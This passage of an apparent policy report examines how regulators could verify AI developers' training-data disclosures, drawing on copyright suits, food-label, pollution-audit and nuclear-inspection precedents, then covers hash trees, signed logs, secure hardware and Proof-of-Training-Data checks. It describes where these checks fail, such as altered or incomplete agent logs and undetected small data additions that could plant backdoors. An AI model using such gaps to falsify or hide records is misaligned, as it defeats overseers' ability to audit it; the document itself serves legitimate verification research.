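Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between a law's aim and the disclosure it requires. California's AB 2013 and the EU's summary both require only level 1 disclosure. Lawmakers wanted to help copyright holders and people worried about their privacy, but these groups need at least level 2a, which no law requires. After objections from industry, California's legislature widened the gap by changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and exact counts to general ranges.

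A higher level does not always help either. Some lawmakers hope that disclosure will lead to less biased models, but a developer can correct for skewed data during training by giving some examples more weight. A model could therefore be unbiased even though its data is skewed, or biased even though its data is representative.

Then there is the enforcement gap. A regulator has to make companies publish, and then find out whether what they published is true. The second task has two parts, which resemble the distinction between an accurate record and a complete one:

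precision = share of the disclosed data that the run really used

recall = share of the data the run used that the developer disclosed

A Verifier that has samples of the reported training data can test precision (whether the model was trained on that data) by checking whether the model predicts the samples unusually well. Recall (whether the report includes all the training data) is much harder to test, because the Verifier must first guess what is missing. Descriptions at level 1 are mostly too general to test, and querying a model can't establish what its labellers earned.

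California has also given developers a reason to disclose little. AB 2013 would probably be enforced through the state's unfair competition law, under which a violation costs at most $2,500. Admitting the use of copyrighted books could lead to a far larger claim. Shen and colleagues think a developer might rationally choose not to comply. The disclosures they read in January 2026 are consistent with this. OpenAI posted a short general description, and Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Anthropic's was the most detailed, but not specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

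### What happened with food labels

Campaigners for AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model. Shen and colleagues examined how well those labels had worked, drawing on a 2015 study of American food law by Lisa Heinzerling. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled products and found that 48 per cent misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

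The 48 per cent is an old figure for two nutrients that are hard to label accurately. Vitamin C breaks down in storage, so a label that was correct at the factory can be wrong by the time the food is sold, and it would be unfair to conclude that half of food companies lied. The example is useful because the labels had a fixed format, a legal basis and a laboratory test that could settle any dispute, yet shoppers still could not see the errors. The agency found the errors only by buying and testing the products.

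Competitors were an imperfect substitute for the agency. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate and blueberry, while the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM over its own health claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 only that POM could sue, and a jury later sided with Coca-Cola, though Shen and colleagues count the suit as a success.

Even accurate labels may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. For labels to have an effect, readers must understand them, have an alternative to switch to, and put enough pressure on the company to change what it does. Most large models learn from as much of the internet as their makers can collect, so a customer who objects to that has few alternatives. Companies can also respond in ways nobody wanted. After American law made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed sesame as an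 ingredient, because over-reporting carried little risk. An AI developer could similarly declare that its data "may include" everything. Shen and colleagues would rather aim disclosures at journalists, academics and nonprofits, who have the time to make sense of them.

No matter how detailed a documentation form is, it leaves out why a team made its choices. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that teams improvise when they build datasets, and that the documentation written afterwards presents the work as a tidy sequence of steps, with no sign that anyone argued for a different choice. He also blames copyright litigation for encouraging secrecy, although the public learned some of these reasons through litigation.

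### What the copyright suits uncovered

When authors sue an AI developer in the United States, they can obtain internal emails, question employees under oath and sometimes inspect the training data. This is an unusual chance to compare the company's public description with its private records.

Meta's paper on its Llama 2 models described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, lawyers for the writers suing the company obtained messages in which employees discussed downloading books from LibGen, a large pirate library. One email suggested not disclosing the company's use of LibGen. The lawyers later told the court that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries through the site Anna's Archive. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the main copyright claim in June 2025, but the downloading was not in doubt.

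"Publicly available" was literally true, since anyone with an internet connection can use LibGen, but a publisher reading the phrase would not have learned that LibGen was used.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 listed public internet information, non-public data from third parties, data from contractors and data the company generated itself as training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup wrote in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, including at least five million from LibGen. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 eligible books.

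The files established what Anthropic possessed, but not what it trained on. The New York Times reported that Anthropic, in settling, said it had not used the pirated works in any publicly released model. An investigator would need the data provenance logs for each released model to test that statement. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, unless it must keep them for other cases. That is a sensible remedy for authors, but it removes material that a later investigator might have wanted to compare with the logs.

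In the OpenAI cases, the data was gone before the lawsuits began. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two datasets, Books1 with 12 billion tokens and Books2 with 55 billion, and described them only as internet-based collections of books. Together they supplied 16 per cent of the text the model saw in training. Authors who sued in 2023 wanted to know which books were in them. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the company had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022, and that the two employees who had assembled them had left.

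The dispute then moved from the contents of the data to the reasons for deleting it. OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason, then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, held that OpenAI could not claim both and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal. Such messages may show why the data was deleted, but they can't replace a list of the titles it contained.

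Accidents can also damage evidence. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a machine on which the newspaper's experts had spent more than 150 hours inspecting training data. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not its file names and folder structure, so the experts could no longer use it to determine where OpenAI had used the newspaper's articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a system change that the newspaper had requested.

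Under the American federal rules on electronic records, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost files were unfavourable only if the party had a duty to preserve them and meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that deletes a dataset a year before anyone sues can argue that it had no such duty. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, presume that a state that will not cooperate is in breach. An AI regulator that wants usable evidence would do better to require developers to keep the data, or at least an index of it, from the start of the training run.

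Even when training data survives, inspecting it can miss some uses of a work. Shen and colleagues mention the court-approved inspection of OpenAI's training data and warn that a search for exact passages can miss paraphrases and translations of the work.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Legislators who distrust self-reports often add an independent auditor, as Illinois has done for AI developers from 2028. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what makes such an auditor honest. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor known for strictness could expect to lose clients.

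The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories. About half carried on as before. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings matched these checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in their chimney gases. According to the repeat measurements, the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the legal limit, which would have looked odd to anyone who plotted them all but could not be seen in any single report.

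These figures show that a clean report was very weak evidence of compliance. Of every 100 factories, 59 were over the limit and auditors failed 7. Even if all 7 were real offenders, 52 of the 93 factories with clean reports were over the limit.

chance of compliance before reading the report = 41 ÷ 100 = 41%

chance of compliance after a clean report = 41 ÷ 93 ≈ 44%

The earlier audits changed a reader's estimate of the chance that a factory complied by three percentage points. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. If that reduction held for the particulate figures, the 52 false passes would fall to about 10, and a factory with a clean report would have an 80 per cent chance of being compliant. The factories also cut their emissions, mostly those that had polluted the most.

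The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat checks. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the history of a training run. But the finding about incentives should carry over to AI fairly well, since it isn't specific to pollution. A law that lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor, with nobody repeating any of the auditor's work, recreates the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

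### Nuclear declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of checking records that states write about themselves. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares three sources of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as trade data, scientific papers and news reports. No source has to be reliable on its own, because a false declaration would go undetected only if it agreed with the other two.

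A state submits an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. The agency then does a sum much like a shopkeeper's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

Measurement error means that the answer is rarely exactly zero. A large or persistent difference prompts the agency to ask where the material went.

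North Korea's first declaration, in 1992, failed a comparison of this kind. North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the particles. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it ages, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same batch. When the agency asked to visit two sites it thought held more waste, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

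In May 2008 North Korea gave American officials more than 18,000 pages of operating records from its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, going back to 1986, according to the US State Department. In June The Washington Post reported that American scientists had found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper. The records concerned plutonium, and North Korea denied that it was enriching uranium. Contaminated equipment from abroad could have left the traces, so they proved little at the time. But in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a working enrichment plant.

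Even if every line about the reactor was accurate, nobody could have learned about enrichment by reading those 18,000 pages, however carefully they cross-checked the figures. Talks on verification broke down at the end of 2008, largely because North Korea would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples.

One weakness of the comparison with AI is that nuclear material is conserved and leaves traces, while a developer can copy or delete a dataset without changing any physical stock. Chip time is closer to something an inspector could reconcile against records. The third stream, open sources, is easier to imitate. Krawec describes the IAEA's open-source database, which collects new items twice a day for analysts to review, and proposes a public version for AI that would include model announcements, patents, research papers and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it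 without permission from any developer or state. It could show that a company's declaration left out a project its own staff had published about, though it would not reveal what happened in a particular training run.

### Why outright fraud may be rare

Someone who knows AI companies might find the comparison with North Korea unfair. False statements to a regulator carry penalties, and for a public company they can bring suits from investors as well. A training run also involves many people and many systems. To falsify its record, a company would have to alter the job logs, the settings, the invoices and the staff's recollections so that they all agreed, and keep them that way for years. If 30 people knew of a falsified run, and each had an independent 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is

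1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60%

The evidence from AI partly supports this view. The copyright suits exposed vague descriptions, silence and deleted data, but no invented training log. Employees at Meta wrote frankly about pirate libraries in messages they must have known a court might read, which is more like carelessness than conspiracy. This is good news for a domestic regulator, because a developer that is merely careless will usually correct its records when asked, and its internal files will be more truthful than its public ones.

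The argument works much better against lies than against omissions. No one has to coordinate a story to write "publicly available data", and hardly anyone risks a fine for it. In Gujarat, each false report required at least an auditor and a factory, but both gained from it, so false reports persisted for years across hundreds of factories. Employees at one company also face the same pressures, including owning shares whose value depends on its success, so their chances of speaking out are not independent. The number of potential witnesses may shrink as models do more of the work. Anthropic has reported that its models already write most of the code it puts into production.

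Few people have been in a position to find fraud, so it is also hard to know how rare it is. The FDA discovered the errors on food labels by testing the food, and the IAEA discovered North Korea's by taking samples at the plant. Nobody has compared a leading AI developer's records with independent evidence of the same training run, except in a handful of lawsuits and voluntary reviews such as METR's.

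## Making records hard to alter

A Verifier who compares a developer's records with other evidence needs to know that nobody altered the records beforehand. Laboratories that test drugs and chemicals faced this problem long before AI developers did. They first used ink and numbered pages to deal with it, and later used software.

### Laboratory rules

The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations (2001) requires staff on laboratory safety studies to write each entry promptly and legibly in ink, and to date it and sign or initial it. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason.

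The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) applies the same ideas to electronic records in drug manufacturing. Data should be attributable to a person, legible, recorded at the time, original (or a true copy) and accurate. Staff may not share logins that allow changes to data, or write results on scrap paper and copy them out later. The person who administers the computer system should not also write the records. The agency also recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, because a missing page leaves a visible gap.

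The FDA also prohibits laboratories from "testing into compliance", which means testing one sample after another until one passes. A laboratory must keep failed and aborted tests in the record, and it needs a documented scientific reason to disregard them. An AI developer under such a rule could not run a dangerous-capability test ten ways and keep only the most reassuring score.

The European Union's *Directive 2004/9/EC* tells inspectors to reconstruct a study by comparing the final report with the plan, the notebooks and the raw data. Inspectors should also try to find out, by interview if possible, whether the named staff had time to do the work. The directive leaves evaluating the scientific design and interpreting any risk to other authorities, so an inspector can approve the records of a badly designed study.

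| Laboratory rule | Equivalent in AI training | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| One person behind every entry | Separate accounts for each engineer and each AI agent | Well, unless agents work under an engineer's account |
| Entries made at the time | Software writes the log during the run | Very well for measurements, less well for decisions made in conversation |
| Corrections leave the old entry readable | Logs that accept additions but no edits | Well |
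| Failed tests stay in the record | Developers keep abandoned runs and poor test results | Well for logs; checkpoints may be too large to keep |
| An independent administrator | Staff outside the research team control the logging system | Partly, since both teams answer to the same management |
| Numbered pages | Numbered log entries | Only for events that pass through the logging system |

These rules don't prevent cheating by themselves. In 2018 the FDA wrote that its inspectors had increasingly found data integrity violations, even though the industry had been subject to such rules for decades.

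### Logs written by software and agents

AI agents now write code and run experiments for developers, and the record of what they did usually comes from the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They also ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks while keeping a separate log. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked calls the model had made. Nobody had tampered with the software, and the records looked complete.

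Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked models and people to spot the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the clean ones. A majority of three human readers flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the clean ones.

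The inspectors' question about working hours also becomes less useful when agents run the experiments, because a group of agents might run hundreds overnight, far more than a person could run in a week. The Verifier would instead have to ask whether there was enough chip time for the experiments.

### Hashes and trees

A July 2025 draft rule from PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, suggests that when someone signs on paper for an electronic record, the signature page could include a hash of the record. A later change to the file would then invalidate the signature.

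A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 fingerprint.

Suppose a developer is about to train on three files. It hashes each one, then hashes the first two fingerprints together, and then hashes that result with the third. The final fingerprint is the root of what cryptographers call a Merkle tree. The developer publishes the root before training starts. Months later, someone removes a single book from the third file. (The fingerprints here are invented and cut to four characters.)

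| What the developer hashes | Before training | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| web.txt | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| code.txt | 03b9 | 03b9 |
| books.txt | e5d2 | a817 |
| The first two fingerprints together | 91fa | 91fa |
| That result with the third fingerprint (the root) | **4d60** | **c23b** |

A Verifier who recalculates the tree from the altered files gets c23b, which doesn't match the published 4d60. If the developer supplies the original fingerprints, which must produce 4d60 when combined up the tree, the Verifier can also see that books.txt changed.

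The tree also lets the developer prove that one file was present without showing the others. To prove it for code.txt, the developer hands over that file and two fingerprints, 7c1e and e5d2. The Verifier hashes code.txt to get 03b9, combines it with 7c1e to get 91fa, combines that with e5d2, and arrives at 4d60. The web pages and books stay private. According to *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses such trees to work out what training data is worth,

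fingerprints needed for the proof = log₂(number of documents)

For a billion documents this is about 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte.

If a file is short and predictable, such as a list of common settings, a competitor could hash likely versions until one matched. Developers can prevent this by adding a random number to the file before hashing it.

Shen and colleagues argued that authors need a way to learn whether a developer used their books. A developer can use a tree like this one to prove that a book was in its data, but not that a book was absent. The proof works only for an exact copy, because even a different page header changes the fingerprint. Nobody can recover data from a root, so if OpenAI had published one for its two deleted book datasets, the authors would still not have known the titles. But a court could have tested whether a surviving copy was genuine.

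A developer can publish roots more than once. *OVIG* (2026) proposes using roots to fix the starting model and the dataset before training begins. *SciCheck* (2026) adds a root for the checkpoints from each pass through the data, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) would commit to the weights and data at every step. Publishing roots more often leaves the developer less time to alter records before they are fixed. All three papers also include ways to test whether the recorded training happened, which is a separate problem from alteration.

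### Chains, signatures and timestamps

A tree suits a fixed set of files, while a log grows all the time. Logs therefore use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, calculates it as

fingerprint of entry n = SHA-256(fingerprint of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

If somebody edits entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. A deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering. But someone who controls the whole log could rewrite it as a new, consistent chain, and only a copy of the latest fingerprint kept elsewhere would reveal the change.

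The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers fingerprints of the contents, so the operator can destroy old contents without breaking the chain. This would help a developer that must delete data, as Anthropic must under its settlement with authors. The log would still prove that a record had existed and when the developer erased it, but no longer what it contained.

A digital signature identifies who vouched for a record. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign the record's fingerprint, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Someone who steals the private key can forge the owner's signature.

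To get a trusted timestamp, the developer sends a file's fingerprint to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the file existed by that time, but not that the developer used it or timestamped no other versions. A Verifier should therefore insist on receiving a single root before the run. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists public append-only logs and blockchains as alternatives, each of which relies on different parties. Rival states might not trust the same service, but they could each store the other's roots.

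The EU could use these tools to close one gap in its rules with very little effort. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice could send the AI Office a 32-byte fingerprint of its model documentation each time it saved a new version. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets and would make any later rewriting detectable.

### A neutral platform: AIBoMGen

Somebody still has to make the fingerprints, and a developer that makes its own can hash whatever it likes. AIBoMGen, the prototype by Vandendriessche and colleagues from January 2026, gives the job to a platform that carries out the training itself:

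1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and the training settings.
2. A scheduler passes the job to a worker machine, which copies the files into an isolated container.
3. The worker trains the model by a fixed procedure and records the software environment, the settings and the results.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs, including the trained model and the logs, and lists the fingerprints in a signed statement.
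5. It compiles everything into an "AI bill of materials", a standard list of what went into the model, and signs that too.
6. It stores the files where only the platform can change them.

Anyone with the platform's public key can then check the signatures, or upload a single file to see whether it matches the recorded fingerprint.

A Verifier has to trust the platform's operator, its software and the single key that signs everything, instead of the developer's account of the job. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. They acknowledge that an attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the process, and that the platform would accept poisoned or biased data in a valid format.

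The platform was tested on one computer with a consumer graphics card. It detected unauthorised changes to every type of file it records. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. Larger files take longer to hash, but the added time should stay small. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 350-gigabyte copy of BLOOM's weights would take about six minutes.

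Inflexibility is a much bigger obstacle than speed. A leading developer changes its training code constantly and would have to get each change approved by the platform. It would also have to run its most valuable model on machines that someone else controls.

### Signed claims at a gate: *Attesting LLM Pipelines*

In March 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed a scheme that lets developers train anywhere but requires their records to be checked when a model moves. The developer signs claims about the training, such as which data, code and software it used, and attaches them to the finished model's fingerprint so that nobody can pass them off as belonging to another file. The settings and the type of hardware appear only as hashes, so a Verifier would have to ask the developer for the originals.

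A second set of claims covers release and lists the model's name and fingerprint, its file format, any code packaged with it, the results of security scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs to run.

A "promotion gate" checks a model's format and any signatures, and scans its files for malicious code, before an organisation uses the model for training, fine-tuning or deployment. It then admits, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a model with no signature, in a format that can run code when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the model tries to contact an outside server when the organisation opens it in a sandbox, the gate blocks it.

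The gate protects well against a stranger who swaps or corrupts a file. It gives a regulator less assurance, because the developer writes and signs the claims about its own training. The regulator must trust both the signer and whoever runs the gate. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme. They plan to try it on compromised software packages, malicious files from model-sharing sites and models with hidden backdoors, and they expect scanning to miss some backdoors.

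### What secure hardware adds

AIBoMGen's operator could in principle falsify its records. Secure hardware is meant to remove the need to trust an operator. One example is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter while it runs.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could sign its own records. The chip creates a pair of keys, and the Verifier receives the public key before any measurements begin. A meter inside the protected area counts the chip's work, and the chip signs the count with the private key, which never leaves the chip. The Verifier can then use the public key to confirm that the count came from that chip. Software in the protected area could also check whether a run used a particular dataset and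 report only the answer, keeping the data and the code confidential.

Several prototypes use such hardware for logging. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention Atlas, which records training steps in a ledger that nobody can edit, and AICert, which ties the settings, data fingerprints and final weights to measurements that a security chip takes when the machine starts. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose not to depend on this hardware, partly because researchers have repeatedly found ways to leak information from Intel's protected environments. They would add it later as an extra layer, which could allow developers to run more of their own code.

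Large training runs are harder to cover. According to O'Gara and colleagues, extending protected environments across many chips is an open problem, and so is verifying a dataset when only some of the chips read it. The owner also keeps the machines in its own building and has plenty of time to tamper with them. If the Verifier doesn't know which chips took part, the developer can report only some of them.

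### False entries and missing entries

All these tools protect a record only after someone writes it, so they also preserve any entry that was false when written.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a harness that kept a hash chain over its own log. They made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Better cryptography cannot solve the problem of missing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for the actions of AI agents, and the argument also applies to training runs. Suppose a developer carries out one run in a month and logs it. If it had also carried out a second run and logged nothing about it, the logs, signatures and timestamps would be identical. Any method that relies on those records alone must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot reliably certify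 that the log is complete.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating AI agents, places independent recording software at points that agents must pass through, such as calls to a model or a tool. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering, but activity that bypasses the recorders leaves no gap.

Zhao recommends naming a "second writer", someone outside the audited party's control who records the same events. Dai and colleagues kept a separate log of this kind, and comparing it with the harness's own log exposed all 28 false records. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records. The records came from short coding tasks on a network where all outgoing traffic had to pass through the logging software.

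If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company keeps its own usage records for billing, which could serve as a record independent of the developer's. A developer that owns its data centres may have no such outside record unless a Verifier installs its own monitoring there. AIBoMGen produces a record for every job it runs, but it would have no record of another model that the developer trained on its own machines.

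## Checking training records against the model

To check whether a log was true when written, a Verifier has to compare it with something the Prover can't easily rewrite, and the model itself is a good candidate. Its weights depend on the training data, the order of that data and the training settings, so repeating the logged steps from one checkpoint should produce the next checkpoint if the log is accurate and different weights if it is false. But the weights usually won't reveal a second model that the Prover trained in secret.

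### Proof-of-Learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure intended for commercial disputes, such as when two companies both claim to have trained the same model, or a customer wants to know whether a contractor did the training it charged for. The trainer keeps a log containing the weights at regular intervals, a list of the examples in every batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes such a log as a way for a regulator to verify how a developer trained a model.

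The Verifier begins with the first checkpoint. The weights of a new model should look like random draws from the distribution the trainer declared, and a standard statistical test can check this layer by layer. A model that started from existing weights needs a second log for those weights, and so on back to a random start. Every log in the chain must pass, so a check that accepts an honest log 98 per cent of the time accepts an honest chain of five only about 90 per cent of the time. Such chains are normal now because developers train models in several stages and companies build on one another's weights.

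Next, the Verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, picks the segments with the largest moves in each pass through the data, and reruns the training for those segments. Jia and colleagues expected a forger's errors to be easiest to detect there. The resulting weights will not match the logged ones exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, so the Verifier allows a small difference. The trainer can keep its data private until the Verifier has chosen the segments, and then hand over only the examples used in those segments. The Verifier uses the hashes in the log to check whether these are the original examples.

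Storage is the main burden for the trainer. For BLOOM, saving the weights alone every 1,000 steps would have taken about 33 terabytes in total.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as honest training. *SciCheck* notes that other researchers later built logs that passed the check with less computing. A treaty partner would need a stronger guarantee anyway, because a state that wants to hide what it trained on may be willing to put more computing into the forgery than into the training.

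### Proof-of-Training-Data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tried to provide a way to check training records against a model. It defines a problem called Proof-of-Training-Data, in which a Prover has to convince a Verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The Prover hands over a training transcript. The Verifier's check should accept nearly every true transcript and reject nearly every false one, even if the forger has more computing power than the original run used.

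The Verifier could repeat the whole run, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every model would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They therefore looked for cheaper ways to test two properties. A transcript is faithful if the listed data and settings lead from each checkpoint to the next. It is unique if the Prover could not have found a second dataset that produces the same final weights through honest training.

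The most direct test of faithfulness is re-execution, for which they use this measure of error:

error = ‖W′ − W‖ ÷ ½ (‖W′ − V‖ + ‖W − V‖)

Here V is the checkpoint at the start of a segment, W is the one the Prover reported for the end, and W′ is the one the Verifier got by repeating the segment. The double bars stand for straight-line distance over all the weights. If the reported and repeated weights are each 10 units from the start and 0.3 units from each other, the error is 3 per cent. If they are 6 units apart, the error is 60 per cent, and the Verifier should ask what else happened in that segment. To decide how much error to tolerate, the Verifier can repeat an honest segment several times and see how much the results vary.

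Re-execution costs as much as the training it repeats, so Choi and colleagues also wanted a test they could afford to run on every segment. They found that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this with a memorisation score:

memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on that text

If the model's average loss is 3.20 on held-out texts and 3.05 on a training text, the score is 0.15. The scores of a segment's texts should jump at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly fade. The Verifier samples the texts and calculates their scores at the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the jump is missing, the Prover probably didn't train on those texts at that point.

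The same scores limit how much of the declared data the Prover can have skipped. Skipped texts should have jumps similar to those of held-out texts, so about a tenth of them should have jumps as small as the smallest tenth among the held-out texts. If only 2 per cent of the declared texts have jumps that small, the Prover can have skipped at most about 20 per cent of the declared texts (0.02 ÷ 0.1).

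A faithful transcript could still fail to be unique. To prevent a Prover from finding a more innocent dataset that fits the same model, Choi and colleagues don't let it choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Both must come from a random seed, which the Prover calculates from the data itself:

seed = H(H(text 1), H(text 2), …, H(last text), r)

H is a hash function, and r is a small random number that the Prover picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing any character in the dataset changes the seed, which gives different starting weights and a completely different data order. If the Prover later substituted another dataset, its checkpoints would not match the order given by the new seed. The Verifier can recalculate the seed from the hashes of the texts without seeing the texts.

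The Verifier compares jumps in memorisation to test whether the Prover followed the prescribed order. At any checkpoint, half of all training texts have a jump above the median. Suppose the Verifier samples 100 texts that should have come just before the checkpoint, and 70 of them have jumps above the median. If the order were wrong, a result that high would occur about once in 25,000 tries.

Nobody has proved that the seed makes a second dataset impossible to find. Choi and colleagues sketch an argument that a random starting point is very unlikely to lead to weights chosen in advance, because every network has an enormous number of equivalent versions. The units in a layer of b units can be renumbered in b × (b − 1) × … × 1 ways without changing the network's output, and training could end near any of these versions. The argument fails for some simple models, such as linear ones, because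 training reaches the same weights from any starting point.

### What the experiments caught

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the 18,000-step run into 18 segments. They also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, for which the research group EleutherAI had published checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. In both families, memorisation of a text peaked at the checkpoint right after the segment containing it. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

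They then simulated false transcripts. With a sample of 1 per cent of the texts, the memorisation test exposed made-up checkpoints. It also distinguished complete segments from ones in which the Prover had skipped 5 per cent of the data. It did not detect extra data, because the Verifier cannot test texts it doesn't have, but re-execution did detect it. The weights from the repeated training clearly differed from the reported ones when a segment contained 50 per cent more web text than declared, or 5 per cent of added computer code.

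The new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training. For each segment, the Verifier does the equivalent of calculating the loss on four 1 per cent samples, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the work of training on the same text:

4 × 0.01 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%

Re-executing one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6 per cent. For a run the size of Grok 4's, even 1.3 per cent comes to about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens.

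Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. The tests therefore can't yet detect copyright violations, or the small additions that can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour). Five per cent of one GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, or some 250 books, so a single book would be about 0.02 per cent of the segment.

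The method also excludes reinforcement learning. The Prover must have the data before training on it to calculate the seed, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own data during training. This gap has become more serious since 2023, as post-training has become more important.

Confidentiality is another obstacle because the Verifier needs the data, weights and code. It also needs chips that can reproduce the run. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover could at first hand over only hashes, and later bring the files to an isolated cluster that both sides trust. If the Verifier has little hardware, they suggest that the Prover could repeat a segment of the run on its own machines and save more checkpoints within it. The two sides would keep dividing the segment until a piece was small enough for the Verifier to check. If the chips took snapshots of the weights during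 the original run, these could help show that the transcript describes training that took place.

### How many segments to repeat

A Verifier that can't repeat the whole run has to choose segments. It can start with any that look suspicious, but it should also pick some at random, in case the Prover has made the false ones look normal. If a share s of the segments is false and the Verifier repeats k random ones, then

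chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10 per cent of segments are false and the Verifier repeats 22 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is false is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 per cent. The number of segments to repeat hardly depends on the length of the run, so the Verifier would have to repeat about 2 per cent of the training in a run of 1,000 segments and about 0.2 per cent in a run of 10,000.

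If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of segments that the Verifier repeats. If the Verifier repeats five segments in a run of 18, it has a 28 per cent chance (5 ÷ 18) of finding the false one.

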